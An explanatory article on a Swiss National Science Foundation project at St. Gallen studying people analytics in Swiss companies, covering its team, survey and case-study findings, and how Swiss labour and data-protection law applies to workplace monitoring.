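# Isabelle Wildhaber and the Swiss research project on people analytics

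## The project, its team and its methods

People analytics is the use of software to analyse data about employees or applicants to support or make personnel decisions. A delivery company, for example, can have a system record how long a worker takes from one door to the next and compare that time with a target. Employees of large Swiss companies described such a system to researchers from the University of St. Gallen, including the labour-law professor Isabelle Wildhaber and her colleague Isabel Ebert. In *Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz*, a legal opinion on employees' say in the use of such systems, Wildhaber and Ebert (2023) report that managers asked workers what they had been doing for eight minutes when the next house was 30 metres away and should have taken 30 seconds.

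Employers monitored their staff electronically long before people analytics, but a camera over a till or a log of door badges yields one kind of record, usually for one purpose. Wildhaber and Ebert see the newer tools as different because they draw on more kinds of data, the systems are linked, and their power of analysis keeps growing. An employer can now combine appraisals, sick days and salaries with location data, sensor readings or logs of social media activity, and two sets of data together can show something about a person that neither showed alone. Gabriel Kasper's doctoral thesis, *People Analytics in privatrechtlichen Arbeitsverhältnissen* (*People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, 2021), grew out of the same research. Its English summary lists slightly different features, starting with ubiquity, since phones and wearable devices can accompany an employee around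 the clock and let an employer collect data almost anywhere. The other two are the linking of systems and the growth of artificial intelligence.

The delivery system only takes measurements, and a manager makes the decisions. It is still an automated decision-making system (ADM system) under Wildhaber and Ebert's definition, which covers any system that predicts, recommends, influences or makes a decision about people, even if a human makes the final decision. They define the term this broadly because, in the companies the team visited, people who could overrule a system's suggestion seldom did. The definition covers simple statistics as well as machine-learning forecasts, so many ADM systems use no artificial intelligence. Terminology in the field is unsettled, and the project's own papers use the terms workforce analytics, HR analytics and datafication.

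The team used a systematic literature review and 27 expert interviews to identify five fields in which employers use these tools. In hiring, software makes a first selection among applicants. Performance management includes programs that track keystrokes, internet use and working time. Compliance management concerns whether staff follow rules. Retention and development includes short recurring staff surveys and programs that suggest career steps or look for talent within the company. The fifth field is the design of work and the workplace, and the closest example in the team's case studies seems to be route planning for drivers. Because the fields are defined by purpose, a single product can belong to more than one. For example, one system in the logistics industry checked whether drivers obeyed traffic rules and also gave them an incentive to save fuel.

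### The programme, the grant and the questions

When the project began, there were no reliable data on how Swiss companies used people analytics, according to *Completed research projects*, a page of FAA-HSG, Wildhaber's research institute at St. Gallen. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the project through its National Research Programme 75 "Big Data" (NRP 75). The Swiss federal government approves the themes of such programmes and the foundation carries them out. NRP 75 ran from 2015 to 2022 with a budget of CHF 25 million, according to its closing report, *Big Data*. An international panel chose 34 research projects, most of them in computing or in applications such as patient monitoring and energy planning. Eight dealt with society, law and ethics, and SBFI's *NRP 75 Big Data*, a fact sheet from the Swiss state secretariat for research, puts the funding for that module at CHF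 5 million.

Weibel's grant was CHF 517,989, close to the average for the eight projects in the module. The figure comes from NFP 75's *Bewilligte Gesuche*, the official list of approved applications dated 1 November 2016 (NFP is the German abbreviation for NRP). The list gives the project's title as "Big Data or Big Brother? – Big Data HR Control Practices and Employee Trust". For the public, the team used another title, which Swissinfo's *Big data and you*, a news report on the programme's launch, translates as "Big Brother in Swiss companies? Trust, data and personal privacy of employees".

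It had three questions, which FAA-HSG sets out:

- Which big data methods were Swiss companies already using in personnel management?
- How far did these methods promote or damage trust in the employer?
- What could companies and lawmakers improve, from the standpoint of management, ethics and law?

The project was designed around trust, partly for economic reasons. Companies buy these tools to become more productive, but if close monitoring costs them the trust of their staff, the gain may disappear. *Big Data or Big Brother*, the University of St. Gallen's record of the project, also lists three things the team expected from the outset to shape how employees saw the tools: the combination of measurements and predictions in use, how the employer put legal requirements into practice (especially data protection), and whether ethical guidelines governed what the employer measured and why. The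 project therefore treated the law both as a subject for lawyers to analyse and as a possible cause of trust or distrust.

### Who did what

Antoinette Weibel, a management scholar, applied for the grant and led the project. Wildhaber was responsible for the legal side and worked on it with Kasper and Ebert. Two institutes at St. Gallen, Wildhaber's own and the Institute for Business Ethics, ran the project jointly.

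Kasper wrote his thesis within the project and helped to collect its data. His survey figures and interviews come from joint work with social scientists, which is unusual for a doctorate in law. NRP 75's *Exceptional scientific achievements for young researchers* reports that the thesis won the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award in 2021. Ebert studied what employers owe their staff under human-rights standards and who is responsible when a tool causes harm. She also co-authored the team's research on organisational control.

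Simon Schafheitle was mainly responsible for that research, which examined how new technology changes the way companies direct and monitor their staff. He is the first author of the project's main paper on control and wrote about trust with Weibel. Ulrich Leicht-Deobald was first author of the project's most prominently published article on ethics, which discusses how algorithmic personnel decisions affect employees' personal integrity. Christoph Schank co-wrote that article and the work on control. An eighth researcher, Thorsten Busch, was on the early team but is not on the institute's later list of members. *Big-data driven workplace surveillance* (Busch, Weibel and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in Ottawa in June 2017, described the planned project as a study combining personnel management, business ethics and labour law.

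Sources differ on the project's dates. The University of St. Gallen and FAA-HSG both give 2017 to 2020, whereas Wildhaber and Ebert give 2018 to 2022. A start in 2017 is better supported, because the speakers at that talk in Ottawa already named the grant as their funding, though they described the study of Swiss companies as still to come. The later dates may reflect the first company survey, in 2018, and the end of the whole programme in 2022.

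### The design announced and the work reported

The University of St. Gallen record describes four modules, each meant to provide input for the next. The team's later reports match the plan quite well for the first three modules but poorly for the fourth.

| Announced | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Interviews with experts, who would advise the team throughout | 26 or 27 interviews; a network of professional partners |
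| A survey of 1,200 Swiss companies | Answers from 158 large companies in 2018; a repeat in 2020 |
| Case studies of leading companies | Five large corporate groups, 2018 to 2020, with over 100 interviews |
| A factorial survey to test causal hypotheses | "Field experiments", and a model that the team discussed with practitioners |

Wildhaber and Ebert report 27 expert interviews, while the abstract of a conference paper filed under the project mentions 26, with people who either produced or used monitoring technology. Both figures probably refer to the same step of the research, and the difference does not affect the results.

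The gap between 1,200 and 158 is more serious. If the team meant to invite 1,200 companies, 158 answers would be a response rate of about 13 percent, which is low but not unusual for a survey of businesses. If the team hoped for 1,200 answers, it got about an eighth of them. The survey covers only large companies, and the questions went mainly to people responsible for personnel, who were better placed to say which tools their company had than how the staff felt about them. For the repeat in 2020, Wildhaber and Ebert report percentages without the number of companies that took part, so it is hard to judge how much of any change between the two years is real.

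For the case studies, the opinion mentions 20 to 25 employees and managers in five corporate groups. This must be the number per company, because Kasper's summary, *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, reports over 100 interviews with employers and employees across the five studies. That is a fairly broad base for qualitative work, and the interviews included employees, whom the survey left out. The plan, though, was to study leading companies in the field, and FAA-HSG describes the purpose as finding "best practices". Five large groups picked on that basis can show how practices work inside a company, but they are a poor guide to how common those practices are in Switzerland or to what happens in small firms.

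The fourth module was to be a factorial survey, in which people judge short invented situations whose details the researchers vary at random. This lets the researchers trace a difference in the answers to the detail that changed. For instance, one group of respondents might read about a company that explains its tracking system to the staff, and another group about an otherwise identical company that does not. If trust is higher in the first group, the explanation is the cause. The team wanted to use this method to test causal hypotheses drawn from the interviews, the company survey and the case studies.

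The project appears not to have published a factorial survey. FAA-HSG's *Publikationsverzeichnis*, Wildhaber's list of the project's publications, has ten titles, and none of them suggests one. Neither do the titles of the talks and papers that the University of St. Gallen files under the project. FAA-HSG does mention "field experiments" among the methods, which may be a loose name for the factorial survey or a sign that the plan changed. A field experiment alters real conditions at a workplace, whereas a factorial survey alters only a description. In FAA-HSG's account of the final phase, the team builds a model from the data, then tests and develops it in dialogue with practitioners. Discussing a model with practitioners is a sensible check, but it can't separate cause from coincidence as random variation can.

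The nearest published substitute is Schafheitle, Weibel and Rickert (2022), in *Exploring Chemistry of Datafication Control*. They applied qualitative comparative analysis to survey data from Switzerland. This method codes each case as having or lacking certain conditions, then searches for the combinations that go together with an outcome, here trust. They conclude that close digital control and trust can coexist if the organisation makes an effort to consider its employees' side. Because the analysis identifies patterns, it leaves open whether considerate employers earn trust by how they use the tools, or whether companies that already enjoy trust also tend to be considerate about tools. The project's evidence on trust is therefore weaker than its evidence on which tools companies use.

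### A guide to the publications

*Quantifizierte Arbeitnehmer* (2020), Wildhaber and Kasper's chapter in a volume for the labour lawyer Wolfgang Portmann, covers the spread of the tools and gives the figures from 2018. Schafheitle, Weibel and colleagues examine how the tools change a company's control of its staff in *No Stone Left Unturned* (2020), an article in *Academy of Management Discoveries*. For an earlier conference version, they drew a framework of eleven connected building blocks from research on electronic performance monitoring and from the expert interviews, refined it in workshops with experts and checked its plausibility with users.

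Work on trust and ethics began with a 2018 conference paper by Busch and colleagues on digital threats to employees' moral agency. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues published *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity* in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2019. That year, Schafheitle's *How do Organizational Members Perceive Datafication Permeated Workplaces* examined a single company from its employees' point of view. Some of the trust research came out well after the grant had ended. A January 2024 paper in the university's record uses interviews with 15 employees to compare a workplace where trust rested on calculation with one where it rested on shared identity, and attributes much of the difference to how leaders explained the technology.

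Legal writing makes up the largest group of the project's publications. Kasper and Wildhaber surveyed data protection and labour law in *Big Data am Arbeitsplatz* (2019). Wildhaber also organised a conference of the same title at St. Gallen, where a Microsoft specialist gave the technical introduction. Pais and Ammann reported on the conference for a Swiss law journal, again under the title *Big Data am Arbeitsplatz* (2019). Kasper and Wildhaber wrote *Diskriminierung durch Algorithmen* (2019), on discrimination by predictive software, with Melinda Lohmann. Kasper's 2021 thesis, the most thorough treatment, compares Swiss law with that of the European Union and the United States. Ebert and Wildhaber examined responsibility and liability in *Piercing the Veil of Opacity* (2021). In *Big Data in the workplace* (2021), they and Jeremias Adams-Prassl proposed Privacy Due Diligence, a process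 by which employers deal with risks to their employees' privacy. The team also made a toolkit to help personnel managers assess the technology and the legal and ethical issues it raises.

The trade union syndicom commissioned the legal opinion of November 2023 as part of "Analytics for the People?", a project it had started a year earlier with AlgorithmWatch CH, an organisation concerned with the effects of algorithmic systems. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Algorithmen am Arbeitsplatz* (2023), the project aimed to help employees and their representatives make their voice heard when such systems are introduced in the workplace. AlgorithmWatch CH led the work and set the questions for the opinion: how the law now regulates employees' participation, which court cases exist, where the gaps are and how lawmakers could close them.

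To answer these questions, Wildhaber and Ebert returned to the NRP 75 data, which comprised both rounds of the company survey and the five case studies, and prepared the data again in aggregated and anonymous form. They studied the interviews mainly to learn how companies involve their staff when they introduce ADM systems, whereas the original project had examined trust.

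## What the project found in Swiss companies

People analytics was common in large Swiss companies by 2018, when the team asked 158 of them which software tools they used to manage their staff. Of these, 102 (64.6 percent) used at least one. *Exploring the Chemistry of Datafication Control*, by Schafheitle, Weibel and Rickert, reports that respondents chose from a list of 15 tools and that the median company had two. The paper apparently uses the same survey, although it gives the number of respondents as 159.

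The team repeated the survey in 2020. Wildhaber and Ebert give the 2020 share for each field of use and the change since 2018. The 2018 shares are in *Your employer might be watching you. Should you care?*, a swissinfo.ch news report for which Weibel gave an interview.

| Field of use | 2018 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention and development | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| Performance management | 37% | 47% | +10 |
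| Hiring | 21% | 39% | +18 |
| Design of work and workplace | 38% | 36% | −2 |
| Compliance management | 18% | 22% | +4 |

Wildhaber and Ebert give the change for hiring as "+18%", but the 2018 figures show that they mean percentage points. An 18 percent rise would have taken the share of companies with hiring tools from 21 percent to only about 25 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the share nearly doubled in two years.

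That is hard to check without a response rate or the size of the 2020 sample. Schafheitle and colleagues call the respondents a convenience sample, meaning the team took the companies it could get, and 22 percent were in finance and insurance. As a rough calculation, if only 60 companies answered in 2020, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 14 points between two random samples, so the 18-point jump for hiring is probably more than noise. The 10-point change for performance management could be noise even with 158 companies in both rounds, and the other three changes are too small to interpret. The calculation covers only chance, so it doesn't rule out that part of the hiring jump arose because companies that had just bought hiring software were keener to answer in 2020.

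The base for the percentages by field is also slightly unclear. Wildhaber and Ebert write in one place of 39 percent of the companies in the survey, but their wording elsewhere suggests 39 percent of the companies that used tools. The difference matters for retention. If 61 percent of all companies had a retention tool in 2018, nearly every company with any tool had one. If the figure refers only to tool users, about 40 percent of all companies had one. swissinfo.ch reports the figures as shares of all the companies surveyed, which seems the more natural reading.

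Most of the tools were simple. Retention ranks first in the table largely because it includes online staff surveys, many of them low-tech. Companies that used more complex algorithms mostly applied them to staff data they had already collected by conventional means, for instance to combine it in a dashboard for the personnel department. Some hiring tools only managed the process, by sending automatic messages or reminders that an applicant had been waiting too long. Very few companies combined psychological tests with software that looks for patterns in the language of an application.

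Some tools were more intrusive. Wildhaber and Ebert write that programs tracking keystrokes and internet use are widespread. In the survey, 22 percent of respondents agreed fully or almost fully that their company observed how employees behaved and worked together. Weibel told swissinfo.ch that most of the actual monitoring took place in compliance, where companies look for signs of insider trading or sexual harassment. Compliance is the least common field in the table, so its ranking does not reliably show how closely companies watch their staff.

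### Consent, understanding and outside advice

Fifty-nine percent of the companies said they obtained employees' consent to people analytics through a general clause in the employment contract. Another 27 percent obtained no consent, 11 percent asked separately for each application, and 3 percent did not answer. Employees may have little choice even when asked separately. One employee in the case studies wondered how voluntary an opt-in was if anyone who refused could expect a consultant to watch them for a whole day.

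Wildhaber and Ebert also report that only 53 percent of employees understood what their employer analysed. However, the survey did not ask employees. Schafheitle and colleagues explain that HR managers rated how much their staff knew about the data and its purpose, so the figure is most likely the share of HR managers who thought their staff understood the analysis. HR managers have some reason to rate their staff's understanding generously, so actual understanding may well have been lower.

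Employees reported on monitoring in a separate survey, the Schweizer HR-Barometer (2020). Of the respondents, 22 percent said their employer monitored their website visits, 14 percent that it monitored the content of work emails, and 7 percent that it tracked their location electronically. Most (82 percent) felt little or no restriction of their privacy. This sounds milder than the employers' answers, but employees can report only the monitoring they know about. If half of them don't understand what their employer analyses, they will miss some of it.

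Companies were also asked in the 2018 survey which outside parties they involved when they designed and used the tools. Consultancies were the most common at 59.6 percent, followed by exchange with other companies (50.9 percent), academics (28.1 percent), trade unions (10.5 percent), company owners (8.8 percent) and business associations (about 5 percent). No company worked with civil society organisations.

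These percentages almost certainly do not describe all 158 companies. With 158 answers, 16 companies would make 10.1 percent and 17 would make 10.8 percent, so 10.5 percent is impossible. None of the other shares fits 158 either, apart from the zero. All of them fit a base of 57: 34 companies for consultancies, 29 for exchange with other companies, 16 for academics, 6 for unions, 5 for owners and 3 for business associations. Wildhaber and Ebert do not state the base, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. If it is right, only a little over half of the 102 companies with tools answered the question, and the union figure rests on six of them. Statistical uncertainty alone would then allow a true share for unions of about 5 to 21 percent. Few companies probably involved unions, but the data are too limited to give the share to a decimal place.

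### Inside five companies

The five corporate groups in the case studies of 2018 to 2020 used systems for customer management and for handling insurance claims, in addition to the tools for drivers and for career planning.

Some companies put information about their systems on the intranet and did little more. Many employees there felt badly informed, and did not know exactly what a system measured, when it did so or what decisions followed. One employee said that when a company announces a goal and ignores people's fears, rumours start that the real purpose is automation. Other companies ran broad campaigns about data and people analytics, and on average their staff were better informed.

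Some companies took a middle course between silence and a campaign by running pilot projects, in which they appointed "power users" from among the staff to explain the technology to colleagues and take in suggestions, praise and complaints. Wildhaber and Ebert see some merit in this, since people may speak more freely to a colleague than in a formal procedure. But it was often unclear whether anything said in a pilot affected the later introduction across the company, and interviewees very rarely described anyone reporting back on a complaint. Companies seldom consulted their workforce collectively, even though the systems covered whole workforces, and employees mostly raised objections individually, through a pilot or with their own manager.

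Employees and managers also disagreed about who was responsible for a decision based on a system's output. Employees saw the boss as clearly responsible, while managers mostly denied responsibility and said that the cause was technical. The managers may often have been sincere, because most companies buy their systems from outside suppliers and may not know exactly what those systems measure or where they go wrong. Kasper's summary, *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, adds that practitioners lacked the confidence and expertise to assess the risks of their own data processing. Still, blaming the software may not help a manager much. According to HIIG's *How People Analytics can affect the perception of fairness in the workplace* (2025), a report from a German research institute, people see managers as less fair when an already unwelcome decision is based on people analytics.

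People could reject a system's recommendation but rarely did, although Wildhaber and Ebert give no count. *Vertrauen aktiv managen* (Weibel, Schafheitle and Rickert, 2024), an article for personnel managers, describes one exception. An international insurer used software to forecast which skills it would need in two to five years, and its personnel department planned to dismiss employees whose skills the software rated as obsolete. After a group of managers protested, the department checked the forecast and found that the supplier had no data specific to insurance. Even a forecast that put jobs at risk went unchecked until managers objected, which suggests that smaller errors in daily use often pass unnoticed.

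At the delivery company described at the start, for example, the system recorded exactly how long a worker took to finish a task, such as delivering goods, but not the traffic or weather. The target of 30 seconds for 30 metres is an easy walking pace, but the worker who took eight minutes had to explain the other seven and a half from memory because the system recorded only the elapsed time.

Winter made the problem worse. Employees reported that the technology made no allowance for slower driving on snow and ice. Some companies treated the readings as beyond dispute and punished drivers for going too slowly or using low gears on icy roads, even though a careful driver would do the same. In companies that had worked to build a culture of learning from mistakes, managers and employees used similar readings mainly to start discussions in regular performance reviews.

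The project's work on ethics suggests that a driver in this position could lose some personal integrity, which means, roughly, acting on one's own convictions and being able to answer for what one does. *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity* (Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithmic personnel decisions follow a logic of efficiency, which can shift the balance from employees' personal integrity towards compliance with rules. The paper also criticises the technology industry for selling the tools as efficient and objective while playing down their possible biases.

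On the icy road, the driver judges that it is safer to go slowly, but the measurement system rewards going fast. After enough penalties, the driver may stop relying on that judgement. The paper's argument is conceptual, though, and it does not measure whether integrity declines. Compliance can also be valuable, since a system that checks whether drivers follow traffic rules may protect other people on the road. The argument is most persuasive where the measure is wrong or leaves out something the employee can see.

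In the case studies, some employees who rejected a system found ways to trick it, and the data then often no longer measured what the company intended. Acceptance was higher where employees could take part, where the company explained the system in terms suited to its audience, and where managers treated errors as something to learn from.

### Four routes to trust

Schafheitle and colleagues tried to identify more systematically when monitoring and trust go together. From the survey they selected 73 companies with above-median use of the tools and coded each as having or lacking five features:

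- **Participation:** employees can add information about themselves to the data.
- **Opt-out:** employees can withdraw from the analysis.
- **Transparency:** employees know what data the employer collects and why.
- **Automation:** the software can do more than describe, up to suggesting or carrying out decisions.
- **Visibility:** the data reach far into employees' conduct, including outside work.

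They coded trust within the company in the same way, as high or not. Five features allow 32 combinations, and the researchers kept those in which at least three quarters of the companies had high trust. When two such combinations differed in only one feature, the method dropped that feature as irrelevant. Four routes remained:

- participation, opt-out and transparency together;
- high visibility, if employees can participate and automation is low;
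- high automation with an opt-out;
- high automation with transparency.

Every company on the first three routes had high trust, as did about 80 percent of those that combined automation with transparency. No single feature was necessary for high trust, and neither extensive data collection nor extensive automation prevented it.

These findings rest on few companies. The authors assign 3 companies to the combination of participation, opt-out and transparency, 7 to the one with high visibility, and about 11 to the automated routes. They put the total at roughly 30 of 72 companies (the paper gives both 72 and 73). Even that may be too high, because they multiplied the method's coverage score, 0.392, by the total number of companies. Coverage normally refers only to the cases with the outcome, here the companies with high trust. On that definition, about 60 percent of the high-trust companies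 fit none of the four routes.

A more serious weakness is that the same HR managers rated both the features and the trust. A manager who thinks well of the company will probably rate both its openness and its trust highly, which alone could produce such a pattern even if employees saw neither. The authors recommend that future studies measure trust from the employees' point of view.

Participation also has a narrow meaning in this study. Employees who can add information to their own data still have no say in whether the company buys the system. Weibel and colleagues use the term more broadly when they report that trust survived in their studies where employees took part in introducing the technology, for example through "super-users". These are much the same as the power users whom Wildhaber and Ebert consider no substitute for formal consultation. Both assessments can be right, because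 an approachable colleague may preserve trust in the employer without giving the workforce any right to be heard.

An employer can lose a good deal of data if staff feel free to opt out. The telecommunications company Swisscom invited employees to join a pilot that used mobile phone and email data to study which kinds of collaboration increased stress. About half of those asked declined, its head of HR analytics told swissinfo.ch.

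### What later Swiss surveys add

The project's percentages are more than six years old and predate the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to current use, especially in hiring. Another Swiss survey supports the project's finding that companies mostly use simple tools. In *HR Analytics in der Schweiz*, Gerber, Krause and Probst found that employers used HR analytics mainly to describe and diagnose, and relied mostly on basic personnel records and staff surveys. More than 80 percent of respondents considered employee satisfaction and engagement relevant reasons for using it. *Nutzenoptimierung von HR Analytics* (2025), a study from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), is about how companies can get more benefit from their analyses and does not measure how common they are.

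Wildhaber and Ebert concluded from their interviews that ADM systems widen the imbalance of power between managers and employees. But Lehmann (2026) later found in *HR-Analytics*, using a survey of nearly 500 Swiss companies, that employees had wider decision-making powers in companies that used HR analytics. There, top management more often left strategic decisions to middle managers, and staff without a management role more often made operational ones. The difference came mainly from decisions on planning work, defining tasks and investing.

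In theory, analytics could lead companies to give employees either more or less freedom to make decisions, as Lehmann explains in the accompanying journal article, *HR analytics* (2026). If data let a company see whether employees act in its interest, it can more safely give them freedom. If employees also see the data, they know more about their own work than head office does, which is another reason to delegate. But head office can use the same data to learn what employees already know, and software that makes decisions itself leaves them less to decide.

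Lehmann weighted the companies to make users and non-users of HR analytics comparable, and controlled for size, industry, strategy, culture and other factors. The result rests on more companies than five case studies and is less likely to be a coincidence, though companies that delegate more may still differ in ways the controls miss. The two findings also concern partly different tools. Lehmann's definition of HR analytics runs from simple dashboards to algorithmic management, and Lehmann notes that some studies of algorithmic management tools alone find the opposite effect. A team leader who receives figures on overtime and resignations can decide more than before, while a driver whose employer times each stop has less to decide. A survey in which dashboards are common could therefore show an average gain even if such drivers have less say in their work.

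## How Swiss law applies to people analytics and where it falls short

No single Swiss statute governs people analytics. An employer who times delivery workers from door to door has to comply with several general laws: the Code of Obligations (which covers employment contracts), the Data Protection Act, the rules on health at work, the bans on discrimination and the Participation Act. Wildhaber and Ebert, describing the law as of November 2023, explain that these requirements are cumulative, so a system that meets one can still violate another.

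### Is the data job-related?

Article 328b lets an employer process data about an employee only if the data concern suitability for the job or are necessary to perform the contract. The provision dates from July 1993, according to swissrights.ch's *OR Art. 328b*, and the 2023 revision of data protection law amended only its second sentence. It protects current and former employees and, by analogy, job applicants.

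A delivery company clearly needs to know that a parcel has arrived, but it is less clear whether it needs to know how long a named worker took between two doors. Strictly, "necessary" means that no milder method would serve the purpose equally well. A company that only wants realistic routes could probably plan them with average times per street, so timing individual workers might fail this test. Wildhaber and Ebert expect, however, that it will be enough for the data to be useful, because most ADM systems serve business purposes. Their forecast is plausible, but it is a weak argument for relaxing the test, since it only shows how many systems a strict reading would affect. According to Pais and Ammann, the High Court of Zurich took an even broader view in 2016, counting everything to do with the employment contract as part of performing it.

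The courts have not settled which data bear on suitability for a job either. Wildhaber and Ebert would exclude data unrelated to work, even if the data correlate with performance. On their view, a company could not select couriers by their taste in music, even if it found that couriers with a certain taste delivered faster. For software that screens an applicant's personality, they would apply the rules for handwriting analysis and psychological tests: the applicant must expressly agree beforehand, the analysis must be limited to suitability for the job, and the results must be traceable, reliable and objective.

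A common way to build hiring software fails the test at an earlier step. Suppose the delivery company takes the data of its ten best couriers, works out what they have in common and ranks applicants by how closely they match. The applicants' data may well concern their suitability, but the company isn't using the couriers' data to assess the couriers' own suitability or to carry out their contracts. Article 328b therefore gives no basis for using the couriers' data, and Wildhaber and Ebert think that employees could often challenge such an analysis successfully. They also object on business grounds that a profile of past successes reproduces past hiring, while a company should want to draw on the talent now available.

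The employer could avoid the problem by analysing so many employees that nobody can pick out an individual without disproportionate effort. The Data Protection Act doesn't apply to anonymised data, and the test under the case law of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is whether the employer has an interest in identifying people again. Wildhaber and Ebert doubt that this test is right if identification would be technically easy. They also point out that group data can harm individuals. A courier put in a "slow" group may suffer from that label even if nobody looked at the courier's own times.

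### The phone case and the limits of consent

For years, Swiss courts disagreed on whether employers could ever go beyond Article 328b. The High Court of Zurich held in 2019 that employers could not, even with the employee's consent. The Federal Supreme Court took the opposite view in judgment 4A_518/2020 of 25 August 2021.

*La fouille illicite de messages privés par l'employeur* (Raedler, 2021) describes a case in which a company dismissed its director of operations. At the company's invitation, he deleted his private data from his work phone before returning it. Some months later, the managing director had his own daughter recover the data. The messages on the phone were gone, but the company got into the former employee's iCloud account and found private WhatsApp conversations. It wanted to use them against his claim for overtime, which came to about two hours a day, according to LawInside's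 *L'exploitabilité des échanges privés de l'employé*.

Wildhaber and Ebert appear to have attached the wrong facts to this judgment. They describe an airline dismissing a woman after a computer-based test marked her as a security risk. Raedler mentions neither an airline nor a test, and those facts match a German case from February 2021 that Wildhaber and Ebert describe next. In that case, the labour court of appeal in Hesse held that an employer could not dismiss a flight attendant on a test result alone without disclosing how the algorithm worked. The mix-up does not affect Wildhaber and Ebert's legal point, but the Swiss judgment concerned a search of private messages, not people analytics.

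Data processing outside Article 328b is presumed unlawful, but the employer can rebut the presumption with a justification from the Data Protection Act: consent, an overriding private or public interest, or a statute. The court held that collecting evidence for a lawsuit could fall within Article 328b, but the company still lost because the court found this search disproportionate, since the company could have questioned colleagues and called them as witnesses. The court confirmed CHF 5,000 in compensation and the exclusion of the messages as evidence.

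datenrecht.ch calls the judgment the first supreme-court precedent on the question, although the court barely discussed the scholarly dispute. Raedler thinks that a 2019 ruling had already settled it by implication. The precedent may also be less solid than it looks, because the company lost on proportionality and the court did not need the other justifications to reach its result. Raedler further criticises the court for saying that processing within Article 328b is presumed lawful. Under the Data Protection Act, processing is lawful anyway unless it violates someone's personality rights, so this presumption adds nothing. The opposite presumption does have an effect, because a delivery company that wanted to follow its couriers' phones in the evening would have to justify doing so.

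Employers would most obviously rely on consent to justify people analytics, and Swiss law is fairly lenient about its form. It allows pre-ticked boxes and does not strictly ban making a contract conditional on consent. But consent must be informed and voluntary. Most companies rely on a general clause in the employment contract, so it is doubtful that employees give informed consent, especially if the system later combines new sets of data or its algorithm changes as it learns. It is also doubtful that their consent is voluntary, because they depend on their employer. For that reason, the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, the supervisory authority, gives consent at work only limited weight.

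The other justifications rarely help employers, because the Federal Supreme Court accepts an employer's overriding interest only with great restraint and few statutes call for business analytics. Wildhaber and Ebert therefore still consider departures from Article 328b hard to justify, although they think the 2021 judgment gives employers somewhat more flexibility.

Employers must also follow the general principles of the Data Protection Act when they process job-related data. Employees must be able to recognise that the employer is collecting data and why. The employer may use the data only for a purpose that it stated, that was evident from the circumstances or that a statute provides for. This restricts analytics considerably, because much of the value of data comes from reusing them. In the case studies, data protection law blocked some applications that labour law would have allowed,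 particularly where companies used the same data for several purposes. If the delivery company collects times to plan routes, it can't simply use them to appraise a courier.

### Recommendations escape the rule on automated decisions

Article 21 of the Data Protection Act covers decisions that are based exclusively on automated processing and that have legal consequences for a person or significantly affect them. The employer must inform the person, who can give their view and have a human review the decision.

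Article 21 would probably apply if software cancelled a courier's shifts after three slow days, but not if the software sent a warning to a manager who then cancelled them. Most ADM systems work in the second way. The distinction would make sense if managers examined the warnings, but people in the companies that the team visited seldom overruled a system. A courier can therefore lose the right to a human review because a manager approved the cancellation, even if the manager never examined the warning.

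In April 2023, a court in Amsterdam treated automatic pricing, ride allocation and the blocking of accounts on suspicion of fraud as automated decisions under the corresponding rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Uber and Ola, the ride-hailing companies that the drivers had sued, therefore had to disclose which factors influenced those decisions. This interpretation does not bind Swiss courts, and it would help little where a manager makes the final decision.

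### The ban on monitoring behaviour

Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Labour Act, which deals with health at work, bars employers from using systems meant to monitor how employees behave at work. This seems at first to prohibit the delivery system. If a system is necessary for other reasons, such as safety or the organisation of work, the employer must design it so that it doesn't impair employees' health or freedom of movement. In its guidance, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) counts location tracking, keyboard logs and AI-based analysis of employee data among the systems covered.

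In 2004, a public-law division of the Federal Supreme Court made the employer's purpose decisive. A system that mainly serves to monitor staff behaviour is illegal, but one that serves a legitimate purpose is allowed even if it also monitors staff, as long as it is proportionate and they know about it in advance. Under this test, a delivery company could defend its timings as a tool for planning routes, but that defence would weaken if managers used the timings mostly to ask workers about missing minutes.

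The court's criminal division changed the test in 2009, when it allowed as evidence a jeweller's recordings of an employee taking cash from the till. The judges held that no statute gave the government sufficient authority to impose a general ban on monitoring behaviour. They therefore read Article 26 as prohibiting monitoring systems only if they can harm employees' health or well-being. A system's purpose became one factor among several, along with how often and for how long it records people. Monitoring that records employees only briefly and occasionally can be lawful even if its main purpose is to watch them.

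Wildhaber and Ebert conclude that employers may monitor behaviour with ADM systems if they do so proportionately. But the jeweller's case supports this conclusion less strongly for a delivery company. A camera over a till films an employee only now and then, while a tracking system records a courier at every door throughout the shift. By the court's criteria of frequency and duration, the tracking system is much more likely to harm health, especially if its targets ignore snow and traffic. Yet the 2009 test also makes the ban harder to apply in advance, because a company knows its purpose when it buys a system but may learn about the strain on its staff only after months of use.

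### Discrimination without a protected characteristic

A system that times couriers can disadvantage some of them even if it doesn't record their age, sex or health. Older workers and people with a bad knee may take longer on the stairs, so walking speed is partly a proxy, or stand-in, for age or disability. Pais and Ammann report a hiring example from the lawyer Boris Dzida, in which software may discriminate simply by preferring applicants who practise a competitive sport.

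Wildhaber, Lohmann and Kasper analysed discrimination by algorithms in a 2019 article, which Wildhaber and Ebert later drew on. Bias can enter when the data contain too few women because the company hired few in the past, when the model gives weight to the wrong measurements, or when managers use the results carelessly. Hardly anyone deliberately programs software to mark down a protected group, so the typical case is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without an objective and proportionate reason.

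Swiss law is poorly prepared for such cases. It has no general equality act for employment like Germany's, only separate rules on characteristics such as sex, disability, genetic make-up and nationality. Article 328 of the Code of Obligations, which requires employers to respect employees' personality, protects everyone and can even cover unequal treatment based on a criminal record or smoking. But it applies only if the employer treats someone clearly worse than many others, without an objective reason and in a way that shows contempt for them. A courier with a bad knee would struggle to prove this against a company that applies the same time limit to everyone. Protection against indirect discrimination is rudimentary, and sanctions are too mild to deter employers.

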